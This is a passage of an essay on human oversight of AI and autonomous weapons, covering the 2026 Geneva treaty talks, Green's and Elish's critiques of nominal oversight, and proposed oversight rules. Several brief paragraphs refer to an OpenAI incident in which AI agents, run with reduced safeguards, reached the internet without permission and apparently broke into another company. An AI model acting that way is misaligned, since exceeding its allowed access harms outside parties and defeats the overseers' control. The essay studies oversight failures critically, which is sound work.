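The treaty's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. It gave the expert group two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty; Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others settled for "develop". A majority of countries wanted binding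 rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. At the UN General Assembly the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

The Red Cross regretted the result. In a statement quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it said that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The OpenAI incident supports that concern, though it involved no weapons and the agents were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. For now, states that want to use autonomous weapons can largely decide for themselves how much control their existing legal duties require.

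### Oversight in name only

A law can require human oversight without making it effective. In "The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms" (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. People defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations don't reliably help. Worse, he argued, having a human overseer makes it easier for an agency to justify using a system that isn't good enough.

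In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame when a system fails and protect the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them in an emergency.

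Both criticisms are stronger when the system is better than its overseer. Our pathologist would have signed off Maria's slide, and a court that saw her signature might conclude that she could have caught the error. The AI Act gives the pathologist some protection because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But no training would have let her read that slide correctly. The EU's product liability rules may help her more, by letting victims sue someone else.

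Green proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. He also proposed that the public should have a chance to review the case. This approach suits systems that surpass their overseers. A hospital could test the pathologist and the machine together, and end her routine overrides if the overrides did harm.

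Another way to defend oversight is to give people questions they can answer. A supervisor who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still apply a rule that any test stops at once if an agent reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI had evidence of such unauthorized access in May. The rule would sometimes stop a harmless test, but repeating a test does much less harm than a break-in at another company. The rule covers only dangers someone has already thought of, a weakness Wiener also saw in fail-safe devices.

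Better rules would also make blame fairer. People at OpenAI other than the on-call staff decided to run the models with reduced safeguards, to let so many agents share one server, and to restart the tests on 7 July. But the on-call staff would be easy to blame for the break-in because two weeks earlier, on 27 June, they had advised against stopping the test.
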